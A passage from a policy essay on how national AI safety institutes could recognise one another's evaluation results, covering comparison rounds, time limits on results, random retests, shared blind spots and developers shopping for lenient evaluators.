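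Each institute would make 1,000 attempts. At $10 per attempt, the average in AISI's study with Irregular, a round would cost about $10,000 per institute, or $100,000 for all ten, plus staff time. An organiser could occasionally present a frozen model as a new release among an institute's ordinary work, to see whether the institute takes as much care when it doesn't know its results will be compared.

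A reassuring result would expire as soon as the developer released a new checkpoint or added tools that could help the model succeed at a task it had failed. Automatic expiry is necessary because, as Brundage and colleagues note, companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new assessment. If the old result stayed valid until someone replaced it, a developer could keep it in force by refusing access. Automatic expiry would require the developer to let evaluators back in to keep its recognition.

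Results need a time limit even if the model doesn't change, because attackers' tools improve. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a new harness or lower token prices will turn a reported failure into a success. The chance of this happening is 14% within three months and 46% within a year. A government willing to accept a risk of about 15% would set the limit at three months. The 5% is invented, but members could estimate the real figure by retesting old failures on frozen models with new harnesses. Warnings based on a genuine success would stay in force until someone showed that the danger had gone.

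Each member would have the right to repeat any test whose result it relies on, without giving a reason. The issuing institute would have to keep its logs, and the developer would have to keep the tested checkpoint available for as long as members can rely on the result. Developers would have to agree to this before the first test, since AISI and most other evaluators can't compel them.

Members should also pick some results for retesting at random. Suppose an institute issues 30 results a year, six of them faulty, and other members retest 10% of all results. If a retest always reveals the fault, the chance of finding at least one of the six is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, rising to about 72% over two years. Random retests would be slow to expose a careless institute, but they would cover work that the comparison rounds miss.

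A member that finds a fault in one of its results would have to tell everyone who relied on that result. To make this possible, members should register their use of a result, much as a manufacturer keeps a list of customers in case of a recall.

### Shared blind spots

If ten institutes follow the same guidance, use the same software and accept one another's results, they may all miss the same danger. Suppose one institute misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. Two institutes with completely independent methods would both miss it only 4% of the time. But suppose that half of the first institute's misses come from a weakness that every institute shares. The results are then quite different:

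| Number of institutes that test the model | All miss the danger, independent methods | All miss the danger, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 10 | Almost never | 10% |

In the last column, the risk stays at or above 10% no matter how many institutes are added. A second test with a different harness and newly written tasks would reduce the risk more than nine further tests that follow the same procedure.

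This is a good argument against making every institute use the same methods, but standard reports and common scoring rules do little harm. The agreement could also require two results before members rely on an important reassurance, the second from a team that wrote its own tasks and harness. One result would still be enough for a warning. The rule would not remove blind spots that come from the whole field's ideas about what is dangerous. In aviation, for example, the FAA and EASA both missed the danger in MCAS.

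### A race to the easiest evaluator

If every member accepts a result from any other, a developer can take its model to the least demanding institute. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists races to the bottom among the problems of the existing system, along with perverse incentives and too little diversity among evaluators. The consortium it proposes would include developers and outside evaluators. That could improve coordination, but it would also give developers a say in the body that coordinates their evaluators.

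A developer could exploit the arrangement even if all the institutes were equally strict. Suppose each has an 80% chance of finding a dangerous ability. A developer that quietly goes to three of them and publishes only the most favourable report has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one report from an institute that missed the ability.

The members can make this harder by registering every test before it begins and publishing at least that it took place. The Network already considers it best practice to preregister tests, which means that evaluators document and approve their planned experiments before they set up the model. Members could also assign models to institutes in rotation. Both measures require the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. Without such a law, a regulator could refuse to rely on any report unless the developer names every other evaluator that tested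 the model.

Comparison rounds would help identify an institute that is lenient because it lacks skill, since its scores would fall well below the reference value. They would be less useful for identifying an institute that tests thoroughly in the rounds but stops early when a developer it values is waiting for results.

### The value of duplicate testing

Chemical regulators saved a great deal of money by ending duplicate tests, but AI evaluators have few duplicate tests to end. In their audit, Reuel and colleagues found hardly any published results accompanied by a second party's score, though their count would not include secret tests. An arrangement that discouraged second tests would make them even rarer.

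Duplicate tests can also reveal errors that nobody was looking for. If the UK and US had accepted Singapore's first score in the Llama pilot, nobody would have had a reason to look for the error in it.

Unlike in chemicals, the main benefit of recognition would therefore be to let a health ministry without a testing team use results on terms it understands, and to free institutes to use their scarce access to unreleased models on questions nobody has tested yet. Institutes should use some of the time saved to deliberately retest the results that matter most.

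Governments might also stop looking at the evidence once an institute had the right status. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The same caution applies to evaluators, so the duty to accept should cover only results that come with their logs or a vetted inspector's account of them.

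*Safer together* supports some specialisation among institutes but warns that relying too heavily on partners in critical areas could be very damaging if diplomatic tensions ended their cooperation. The American request to withhold models from AISI makes this a realistic concern. A government that joins should keep enough staff to run a small test of its own and to read another institute's logs. For the health ministry, this might mean two or three engineers who take part in the comparison rounds and can take over the most urgent tests if a partner withdraws.
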